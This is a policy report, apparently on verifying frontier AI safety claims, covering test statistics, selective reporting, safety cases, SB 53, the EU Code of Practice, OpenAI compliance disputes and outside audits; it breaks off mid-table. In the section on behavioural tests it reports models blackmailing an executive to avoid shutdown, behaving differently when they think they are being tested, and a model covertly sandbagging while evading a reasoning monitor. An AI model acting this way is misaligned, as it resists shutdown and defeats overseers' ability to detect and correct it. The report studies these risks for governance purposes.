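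A high block rate can make a filter look stronger than it is. In the invented framework, the filters had to block 98% of 1,000 harmful requests. If each request has an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. A real attacker could do better by learning from each failure, or worse if the company closes the account after the fifth attempt. An assessor therefore learns more by giving skilled testers two weeks and recording how long they need, how useful the answers are, and whether the company's monitoring detects them.

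### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests, chosen independently, and it doesn't help with any of them. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 requests is (1 − *p*)^100. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3% and lower when *p* is higher, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% at 95% confidence.

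| Clean runs, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no run fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. A bound of 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because it would mean 100 harmful answers a month if people send 10,000 such requests in that time.

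The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, a condition that is easy to violate. If testers make ten attempts at each of ten requests, and the model always reacts to the same request in the same way, they have effectively run only ten tests. The upper bound is then 26%, even though the testers can truthfully report 100 clean runs. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the sample, and an attacker can choose a different kind.

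### Leaving out the bad batches

These figures mean little if the developer chooses which runs to report. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and a team tests in batches of 50 runs. A single batch has a 36% chance of containing no failures (0.98^50). With five batches, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 90%. The team can then truthfully report "50 runs, no failures" by leaving out the other batches. All five batches together would contain five failures in 250 runs on average, which matches the true rate.

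Selection also lowers the confidence level. A reader who sees one clean batch of 50 would conclude that the failure rate is probably below 5.8%. If the true rate is exactly 5.8%, a single batch will still come back clean, and so mislead the reader, 5% of the time. Reporting only the best of five batches raises that chance to 23%.

A team can bias its results without intending to cheat. It finds a failure in the first batch, blames a faulty setting, corrects it and starts again. The second failure seems to come from a badly worded request, so the team drops that request. Each decision may be reasonable, but the team only looks for faults in the test when it dislikes the result, and it stops when it gets a clean one. If an engineer has repaired a filter, the team should test the new version on fresh requests, fix the number of runs beforehand, and report the earlier batches too.

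An inspector could find the missing batches by checking a register that automatically numbers every run before it starts. The register should record each run's time, model and test versions, settings and result, and the reason for excluding any run. Testers should write down in advance how many runs they plan, and should not be able to delete entries. If the report mentions 50 runs and the register contains 250, the inspector can ask about the other 200. Computing bills offer a rough check on the register, since 250 runs cost about five times as much as 50.

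The Code requires some of this. Signatories must give the AI Office all test results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request. They must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and keep track of key decisions. But a team could argue that an abandoned batch wasn't relevant, and random samples from the clean batch would look good. The Code does not specifically require a register of every run, though the AI Office could ask whether one exists.

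### What banks did when they measured their own risk

Banking gives the best evidence on whether firms skew such measurements in their own favor. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

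*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) shows, using German loan records, that banks systematically underreported risk under these rules. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a company might have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined the capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet do so. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default.

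In their 2021 working paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where the estimates counted toward capital requirements. Across the 45 banks that used the new system, capital requirements for the loans concerned would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher if they had reflected actual defaults. Interest rates on these loans were at least as high as on the others, which suggests that the banks knew about risks that their reported estimates left out. Underreporting was worse at banks short of capital, and the mismatch between capital requirements and losses was worse where the rules gave banks more discretion.

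Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The error was larger for loans that banks made after the reform than for those they made just before it. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about fraud, and compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

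Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that each bank reported for large American loans shared by several banks. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, especially when the loan was large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

An earlier version of the study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), covered 15 banks and about 7,600 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. The largest difference it found in the estimated probability of default was about one percentage point, enough to change the assets used to calculate a typical loan's capital requirement by 33%. Slides with the same title give a figure of up to 20%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two findings suggest that the poorly capitalised banks were not simply more optimistic.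 The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks, and these banks' estimates explained less of the interest rates they set, which optimism alone would not predict.

Assessors can disagree without being biased. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the median bank. Many did differ consistently in how much they expected to lose if a borrower defaulted. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link disagreement to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

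An AI developer also gains from a low measurement, because it can launch sooner and spend less on safeguards. Like the banks, it designs the measurement itself, usually without a regulator approving the method beforehand. But while a bank saved money with every reduction in its estimate, a developer gains little by reporting a score of 10 instead of 12 if both are on the same side of the threshold. The temptation to report a lower score is strongest near the threshold, so a regulator should look closely at scores that fall just below it.

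The other important difference is that loans go bad often enough to expose a poor estimate within a few years, whereas bias in a test for a catastrophic risk could go unnoticed for much longer. No one has measured whether AI developers' tests are biased in this way. Researchers could begin as Plosser and Santos did, by having separate teams assess the same model without seeing each other's results. In the German data, underreporting seemed weaker for the very few companies that had an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

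### What behavioural tests can't show

Even a developer that reports every run can only report what the model did during the tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this is not enough for some of the most serious risks, because tests can show that a model is able to write a working cyberattack but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that never pursues a hidden objective in a test may have none or may be concealing one, and since the results would be identical in both cases, more tests of the same kind would not help.

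| What the developer claims | Whether behavioural tests are enough, according to Seth and Sankarapu |
|---|---|
| The model's bias or error rate stays within a stated limit | Yes |
| The model has a particular ability | Yes |
| The model has no hidden objective | No |
| The model does not deceive its testers | No |

Concealment requires a model to behave differently when it is being tested, and some evidence suggests that models do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models in a fictional company and gave them a reason to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it said it was being tested. The scenario was contrived, and the model's statements may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Still, a tester who mostly saw runs where the model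 said it was being tested would badly underestimate the risk of blackmail.

The Opus 4.6 system card reports that Apollo Research found no glaring signs of hostile aims in its early testing. However, the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that appears when it is being deceptive. They cite a study in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite an exercise in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding a hidden objective than a team with neither those tools nor access to the data. The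 tools may therefore not explain the whole difference. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are immature, and propose a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement.

Defenders of behavioural tests reply that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on imperfect tests and reach useful decisions. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how an aircraft can fail much better than how an AI model can. A stronger reply is that a developer can design its safeguards on the assumption that the model is hostile. Behavioural tests can then measure how well the safeguards hold when testers play the part of a hostile model and try to get past them. Seth and Sankarapu regard this approach, known as AI control, as a complement to evidence from inside the model. The conclusions from AI control hold only as long as the safeguards stay in place.

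Seth and Sankarapu may also overstate what the laws require. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires proof that a model has no hidden objective. Signatories to the Code already commit to minimising the risk that a model deceives its testers, and to giving testers access to its internal activity where appropriate. A developer can therefore comply even if its evidence on loss of control is weaker than its evidence on biological risk, but it should say so in its report and allow a wider safety margin.

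### Recording the argument in a safety case

Test results don't explain by themselves why a model is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Code requires something close to one. Signatories must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe their safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Here is a short invented example for biological risk:

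| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't guide a novice through the hardest laboratory steps. | With its refusal training removed, it solved 28 of 100 problems. The limit is 40. | Someone gets a much higher score with better tools. |
| If it could, the safeguards would stop most attempts. | It gave no harmful answers to 300 independent requests. | A new jailbreak spreads online. |
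| The company would notice a persistent attacker. | In a drill, staff closed the tester's account within two hours. | Attackers spread their requests over many accounts. |

The third column is the most useful because it shows staff what to watch for after release. It also gives critics a starting point, since weak safety cases often list plenty of evidence but omit what would change the conclusion.

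### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed for decades.

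BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the accident. The safety case should have identified the danger, but Haddon-Cave called its production "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" in its analysis, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without checking it properly.

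Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that there were none. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written with the people who operate the equipment.

The Nimrod is a single case, and the inquiry examined it because the aircraft had crashed, so it can't show how often safety cases fail. Its hazard was also physical, and a careful engineer could have found it by looking at the pipe and the fuel system together, whereas an AI tester may not know what to look for. But the assumption behind the failure could easily arise at an AI company. If five models have gone on sale without a disaster, staff may expect the sixth to be safe and write the safety case on that assumption.

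An inspector can look for the same symptoms. In this invented extract, the conclusion does not depend on the work that is supposed to support it:

> Resistance of filters to new jailbreaks: open. Owner: to be confirmed. Overall biological risk: acceptable.

The inspector should ask who judged the risk acceptable while the first item was still open, and whether the engineers who run the filters have read the document.

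## Approving release and declaring compliance

Someone at the company has to read the safety case and decide whether to release the model, and SB 53 lets the developer choose who. The framework it requires only has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use one extensively in-house. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also explain to the AI Office how they reached the decision and whether outside advice informed it. The developer then sends or publishes documents about the model, which can be accurate without the company stating in them that it followed its framework.

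### The decision and its record

OpenAI's public *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the internal Safeguards Report that the company's Safety Advisory Group and leaders used when they approved Astra. The report includes details that could help an attacker.

OpenAI ran four tests of whether Astra could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, which the Preparedness Framework calls "High" capability. Each test had a threshold based on the performance of human experts.

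| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the thresholds if refusals count as successes, and two if they don't. OpenAI counted them as successes and, as a precaution, treated the model as "High", although it thought two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative. Astra reached none of the thresholds on four further tests for the next level, "Critical".

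Other results were harder to reconcile. OpenAI's experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI still gave Astra its highest cyber rating. The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it broke fewer restrictions in tests. The company said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but did not specify the limit in that passage. Whoever approves the next model will therefore have to interpret the phrase, perhaps a few days before launch.

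A useful approval record identifies the exact version of the model and includes the testers' own results, any objections and the answers to them, and any conditions on the release. If a biosecurity specialist thinks the filters are too weak and the head of safety overrules her, an inspector can read her objection and judge whether the answer was reasonable. If a company has approved 20 models with no recorded objections, its specialists may have agreed every time, or they may have learned not to put disagreement in writing. Lawyers sometimes encourage them not to, because a written warning can become evidence against the company after an accident.

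### What the developer sends and publishes

ISO/IEC 17050 is the international standard for a manufacturer's declaration of conformity. The issuer identifies the product, lists the requirements it meets and states any limits on the declaration's validity. An authorised person signs and dates the declaration. The second part of the standard covers the supporting file, which lets an authority trace the declaration back to the test results.

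Frontier developers produce two documents whose purposes partly overlap. The Code calls for a Safety and Security Model Report, and SB 53 calls for a transparency report.

| | Supplier's declaration (ISO/IEC 17050) | Model Report (Code of Practice) | Transparency report (SB 53, large developers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main content** | The product meets the listed requirements | Why the model's systemic risks are acceptable | Basic facts about the model; summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluators' role and other steps taken under the framework |
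| **Reader** | Customers and authorities | AI Office; the public gets a summary if that helps to assess or reduce risk | The public |
| **Timing** | When the issuer makes the claim | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office already has an interim report | Before or at release |
| **Evidence** | In a separate file | In the report | Summarized |
| **Named signatory** | Required | Not required, but the report explains how the company made the decision | Not required |

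Only the supplier's declaration has to state that something conforms. A transparency report comes close because it must summarize the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework, but the developer could do this without mentioning any it skipped. The Model Report contains a fuller argument, most of which the public never sees.

OpenAI treats the two reports as one in its Frontier Governance Framework. It says it documents its results in a Model Report, "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under the Californian law, and also publishes details in system cards. The public gets the system card, not the Model Report, but it is unclear which of the Model Report's results must appear in it.

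### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

California doesn't require developers to sign a declaration of compliance, but SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans cover statements made outside the transparency report, such as in an interview or a blog post.

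The exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its filters blocked 98% of harmful requests, then discovers that a software fault had inflated the figure. If staff had checked the software properly, the exception probably applies. An executive who calls a model harmless without opening the test results may be sincere, but the statement is hardly reasonable. A team that reports "50 runs, no failures" after discarding four worse batches has made a true statement, but a court could still find it misleading.

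The statute does not define "materially". Elsewhere in American law, a false statement is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important to the decision at hand. A wrong list of supported languages would probably not be material, but a wrong figure for the filters probably would be.

The exception covers only statements. If a developer honestly misreads its framework and skips a test, it may have a defence against a charge of misleading the public, but the state can still fine it for not following the framework.

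### A declaration for an invented model

A developer could combine the discipline of ISO/IEC 17050 with the content of a transparency report. Here is a short declaration by an invented company, Tern AI:

> Tern AI declares that its model Tern 4, version 4.0.2, meets version 3 of the company's safety framework, apart from the two departures listed below. The declaration covers use through the company's website. It lapses if the company trains the model further or gives it new tools. The head of safety and the chief executive signed it on 3 March 2027.

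| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The final version scored below the limit of 40 on the biosecurity test. | It solved 28 of 100 laboratory problems with its refusal training removed (test register, runs 2,201 to 3,200). |
| The filters block at least 98% of the harmful requests in the test set. | They blocked 984 of 1,000 (test register, runs 3,201 to 4,200). |
| Two people approved every copy of the model weights. | The access log for January and February lists six copies and twelve approvals. |

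| Departure from the framework | Reason and effect |
|---|---|
| One laboratory problem received nine attempts instead of ten. | A server failed. The model failed all nine, and counting the problem as solved would raise the score only to 29. |
| The framework requires an outside review of the cyberattack tests before release. The reviewer has not finished. | The company sent the data late. Until the review is complete, only 200 selected customers can use the model. |

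An inspector with access to the register and the log could check the three claims in an afternoon. The first departure is trivial, but the second is serious, even though limiting access reduces the danger, because Tern AI released the model before completing a check it had promised.

By describing the second departure, the company avoids misleading anyone, but it also gives the Attorney General a written admission that it broke its framework. SB 53 makes no allowance for departures that a developer discloses, although the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation is. A cautious lawyer would therefore delete the second table. A developer can reduce this problem by writing an exceptions procedure into the framework. For instance, the framework could let the head of safety postpone an outside review for 30 days, provided the company publishes the reasons and restricts access in the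 meantime.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

The first public dispute over a developer's compliance with SB 53 was about how to read one clause. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the framework required special safeguards to prevent a model at this level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

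OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI, the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its conclusion about autonomy on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53.

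The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, the bill's co-sponsor, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

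This dispute depends partly on what OpenAI's framework meant on the day of the release. If OpenAI's reading was already the natural one, the system card only explained it. But if the card changed a requirement, OpenAI altered its framework while approving a model, and would also have had to publish a justification if the change was material.

The other question is what to do when nobody can measure the deciding condition. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was still developing better tests. In the governance framework it published three months later, OpenAI described treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. The same caution in February would have favoured applying the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that its experts had ruled out autonomy as far as the proxy tests allowed. An outsider would need to see the proxy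 results and the advisory group's reasoning to assess that reply.

### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, was that the system cards for three OpenAI releases had no sections matching the four risk categories in the company's Frontier Governance Framework and did not give the framework's tiers, from one to three. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of a Fortune report, lists the releases as a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project was most worried about loss of control, because the older Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for it. It argued that without the tier, nobody could work out whether Astra had the safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required.

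OpenAI rejected the accusation. It told Fortune that it invests heavily in assessing emerging risks and developing safeguards, and that it publishes the results in its system cards and frameworks. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework and repeated that the governance framework explains how those practices fit the law.

The governance framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI does not explicitly promise to publish a model's tier. It commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. Capital therefore goes further than the framework when it says that every new model should receive a tier in all four categories. But OpenAI also says that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and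 that the results go into the report it equates with SB 53's transparency report. The law requires that report to be public and to summarize the results. If a tier is one of the results, the Midas Project has a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have published it.

A reader can make a good guess at Astra's tier in two of the categories. Its Critical rating for cybersecurity corresponds to the governance framework's Tier 3, and its High rating for biology and chemistry resembles Tier 2. The complaint is stronger for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework's only close equivalent is its rating for AI self-improvement, on which Astra did not reach High.

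Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Some of OpenAI's results suggest that Astra belongs in this tier. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In a separate sabotage exercise, however, a specialised monitor that could also see the model's actions detected almost every attempt. In both cases, OpenAI had instructed the model to misbehave. This evidence could support either Tier 1 or Tier 2, which is a good reason for OpenAI to tell readers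 which it chose.

If OpenAI published a rating of "Tier 2" for loss of control, readers would learn how it judged the risk but not which safeguards it had to apply, because the governance framework does not assign particular safeguards to any tier for that risk. The Midas Project's point about checking the safeguards is therefore a criticism of how the framework is written.

The dispute also combines two possible violations. OpenAI might have reviewed the tiers internally without publishing them, which would only raise the question of whether the transparency report was complete. Or it might never have reviewed them, which would be a failure to follow the framework. It is impossible to tell which happened from public documents, but the approval record could show it. No court or regulator is known to have found that OpenAI broke SB 53 with any of these releases. According to the Los Angeles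 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's November 2026 lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack and relies on claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices.

### Employers' silence under Local Law 144

Researchers in New York faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

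For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and transparency notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and transparency notices from 13 (about 3%).

The figures don't show that most of the other employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which under the city's rules means, roughly, that its output must count for more than any other factor. Employers judge this for themselves. One company may not use such software, another may use it but give more weight to recruiters' opinions, and a third may rely on it entirely and ignore the law. None of the three would have an audit on its careers page. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an employer publishes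 nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it complied.

The published audits may also overrepresent favourable results. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the ratios the students found were above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have decided that the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

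A missing report is more informative in frontier AI, because there are few developers and each one announces its models. If a company above the revenue threshold releases a model that it trained with 10^27 operations and publishes no transparency report, it has almost certainly broken SB 53. A missing item within a report, though, is as ambiguous as a missing audit. If a report gives no loss-of-control tier, the company may not have assessed the risk, may have assessed it privately, or may have thought the framework didn't call for a tier. Regulators could easily remove the ambiguity by asking for an entry under every heading, even if the entry is "not assessed", with a reason.

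### Companies' verdicts on their own controls

A complete declaration can still be too favourable. American financial regulation allows a direct comparison of companies' own findings with those of auditors. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, such as a rule that two people approve large payments, and declare whether those controls work. At larger companies, an outside auditor examines the same controls.

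In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham studied audit records from the early years of this requirement. They found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of the weaknesses that companies had not yet corrected, mostly by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did. This matters because managers cannot declare their controls effective if there is a "material weakness", the most serious class.

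The three-quarters figure probably exaggerates how poor the companies were at finding faults. It leaves out weaknesses that they found and fixed before the end of the year, and some managers may have looked less hard because they knew an auditor was coming. The auditors may also have rated weaknesses too severely, since being too lenient risks a lawsuit while being too strict only annoys the client. Still, the gap between the companies' severity ratings and the auditors' is what one would expect if people judge their own work generously, and it appeared even though the companies knew that someone would check.

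A frontier developer makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a model is in Tier 1 or Tier 2, or whether a failed test is a "minor" departure. SB 53 does not require anyone to repeat that judgement. The accounting results suggest that a regulator with little time should review the company's severity ratings before looking for faults the company missed, because the ratings are already written down and take less work to check.

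### Signs that approval is a formality

An inspector can compare each document's history with the time of the launch. If the first complete draft of the risk report is dated two days after the model went on sale, the approver cannot have read it before approving the launch. The Code lets developers submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, so the date alone doesn't prove a violation, but the interim report must already give the reasons for going ahead.

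A company that rereads its published reports will probably find things to correct. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. On 9 September it expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests and removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. OpenAI dated and explained these changes in a public log.

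Ratings can be late as well as missing. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have reached a level at which OpenAI's policies required a temporary pause in development. OpenAI announced its first Critical rating, for Astra, in September. In the meantime, it had decided that Astra might reach that level and had tightened its controls. A regulator should ask when the company first suspected that a model had crossed a threshold, and what it did that week.

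Exceptions without reasons are easy to find. Suppose a company's file contains 12 waivers for skipped tests, each marked "approved, business need". The approver may have considered every case carefully, but left no evidence of it. The problem is worse if all 12 waivers date from the two days before a launch.

A launch history with no delays is another warning sign, but OpenAI's has a few. In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone its open-weight model to run more safety tests, and the company released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version the following month. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and restricted its use at first. These steps slowed the company down, so it is hard to call its approval process a mere formality. But the 2026 measures followed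 an attack on another company, and it was unclear from the 2025 announcement whether a test had gone badly or the work was unfinished. Neither is a clear case of an approver refusing to sign because of a result. Such refusals may happen without publicity, so inspectors should ask for the approval forms of models that launched late or never launched.

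## Using outside evaluators and auditors

An outsider with access to OpenAI's approval records could have found out whether the company reviewed its tiers for loss of control. Developers already allow some outside checks, and the law is beginning to require them. But these checks serve different purposes, and a company that passes one kind may fail another.

### Testing a model, checking promises and auditing a company

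The invented framework forbids release without strong filters if a model solves 40 or more of 100 laboratory problems. An outside evaluator can write its own problems, test the model on them and report what the model can do. A compliance reviewer checks whether the company's staff tested the final version, allowed ten attempts at each problem and acted on the result. An auditor of the whole organisation would also ask whether the biosecurity team can delay a launch, how well the company guards its model weights, and what employees let the model do internally.

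*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. If a framework set an exam limit of 40 problems when the sensible limit was 20, a developer could pass the compliance review and fail the adequacy review. Some advocates care mainly about the product. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a writer from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes outside verification, calls for "an independent crash test" of the models instead of an audit of whether a company kept its word. A crash test would expose a dangerous model that had passed a useless exam, but it would not reveal that the company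 skips its own exam whenever a launch is close.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest audits. Auditors with access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues insist that audits cover the whole company because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

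### What the laws require

The Code of Practice requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model ...", with two exceptions (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The first applies if the signatory's model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second applies if the signatory started looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

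The second exception is reasonable, since few organisations can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. But a developer could offer so little time or access that no serious evaluator would take the job. An inspector should read the call for evaluators and ask the organisations that declined why. Article 55 itself does not require outside evaluators, so Meta, which didn't sign the Code, has no explicit duty to use any.

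The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to retain an independent third party every year for a compliance audit. This duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, although some other parts of the Act apply a year earlier.

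The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out its duties. Officials could learn a good deal from this assessment about whether the head of safety has real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

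The Illinois statute limits the audit to section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported its incidents. Nor does the auditor have to test a model or decide whether the company's thresholds make sense. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act's obligations. According to the guide, a company that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

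California has chosen to regulate auditors, but neither of the two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires a developer to hire one. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. A developer's main incentive to take part is that, if someone sues over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

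From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be on a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It would probably include a review of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but not a test of a model's ability to answer questions about viruses. Registration does not prove that an auditor is skilled, since auditors submit a description of their services and methods and the state publishes a notice that it does not endorse them.

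Connecticut has gone a little further than California. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot created by a state law enacted in spring 2026. Under the pilot, the consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The essay also reports that the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that could displace state rules, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers.

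| Scheme | Does a developer have to use it? | What the outsider does |
|---|---|---|
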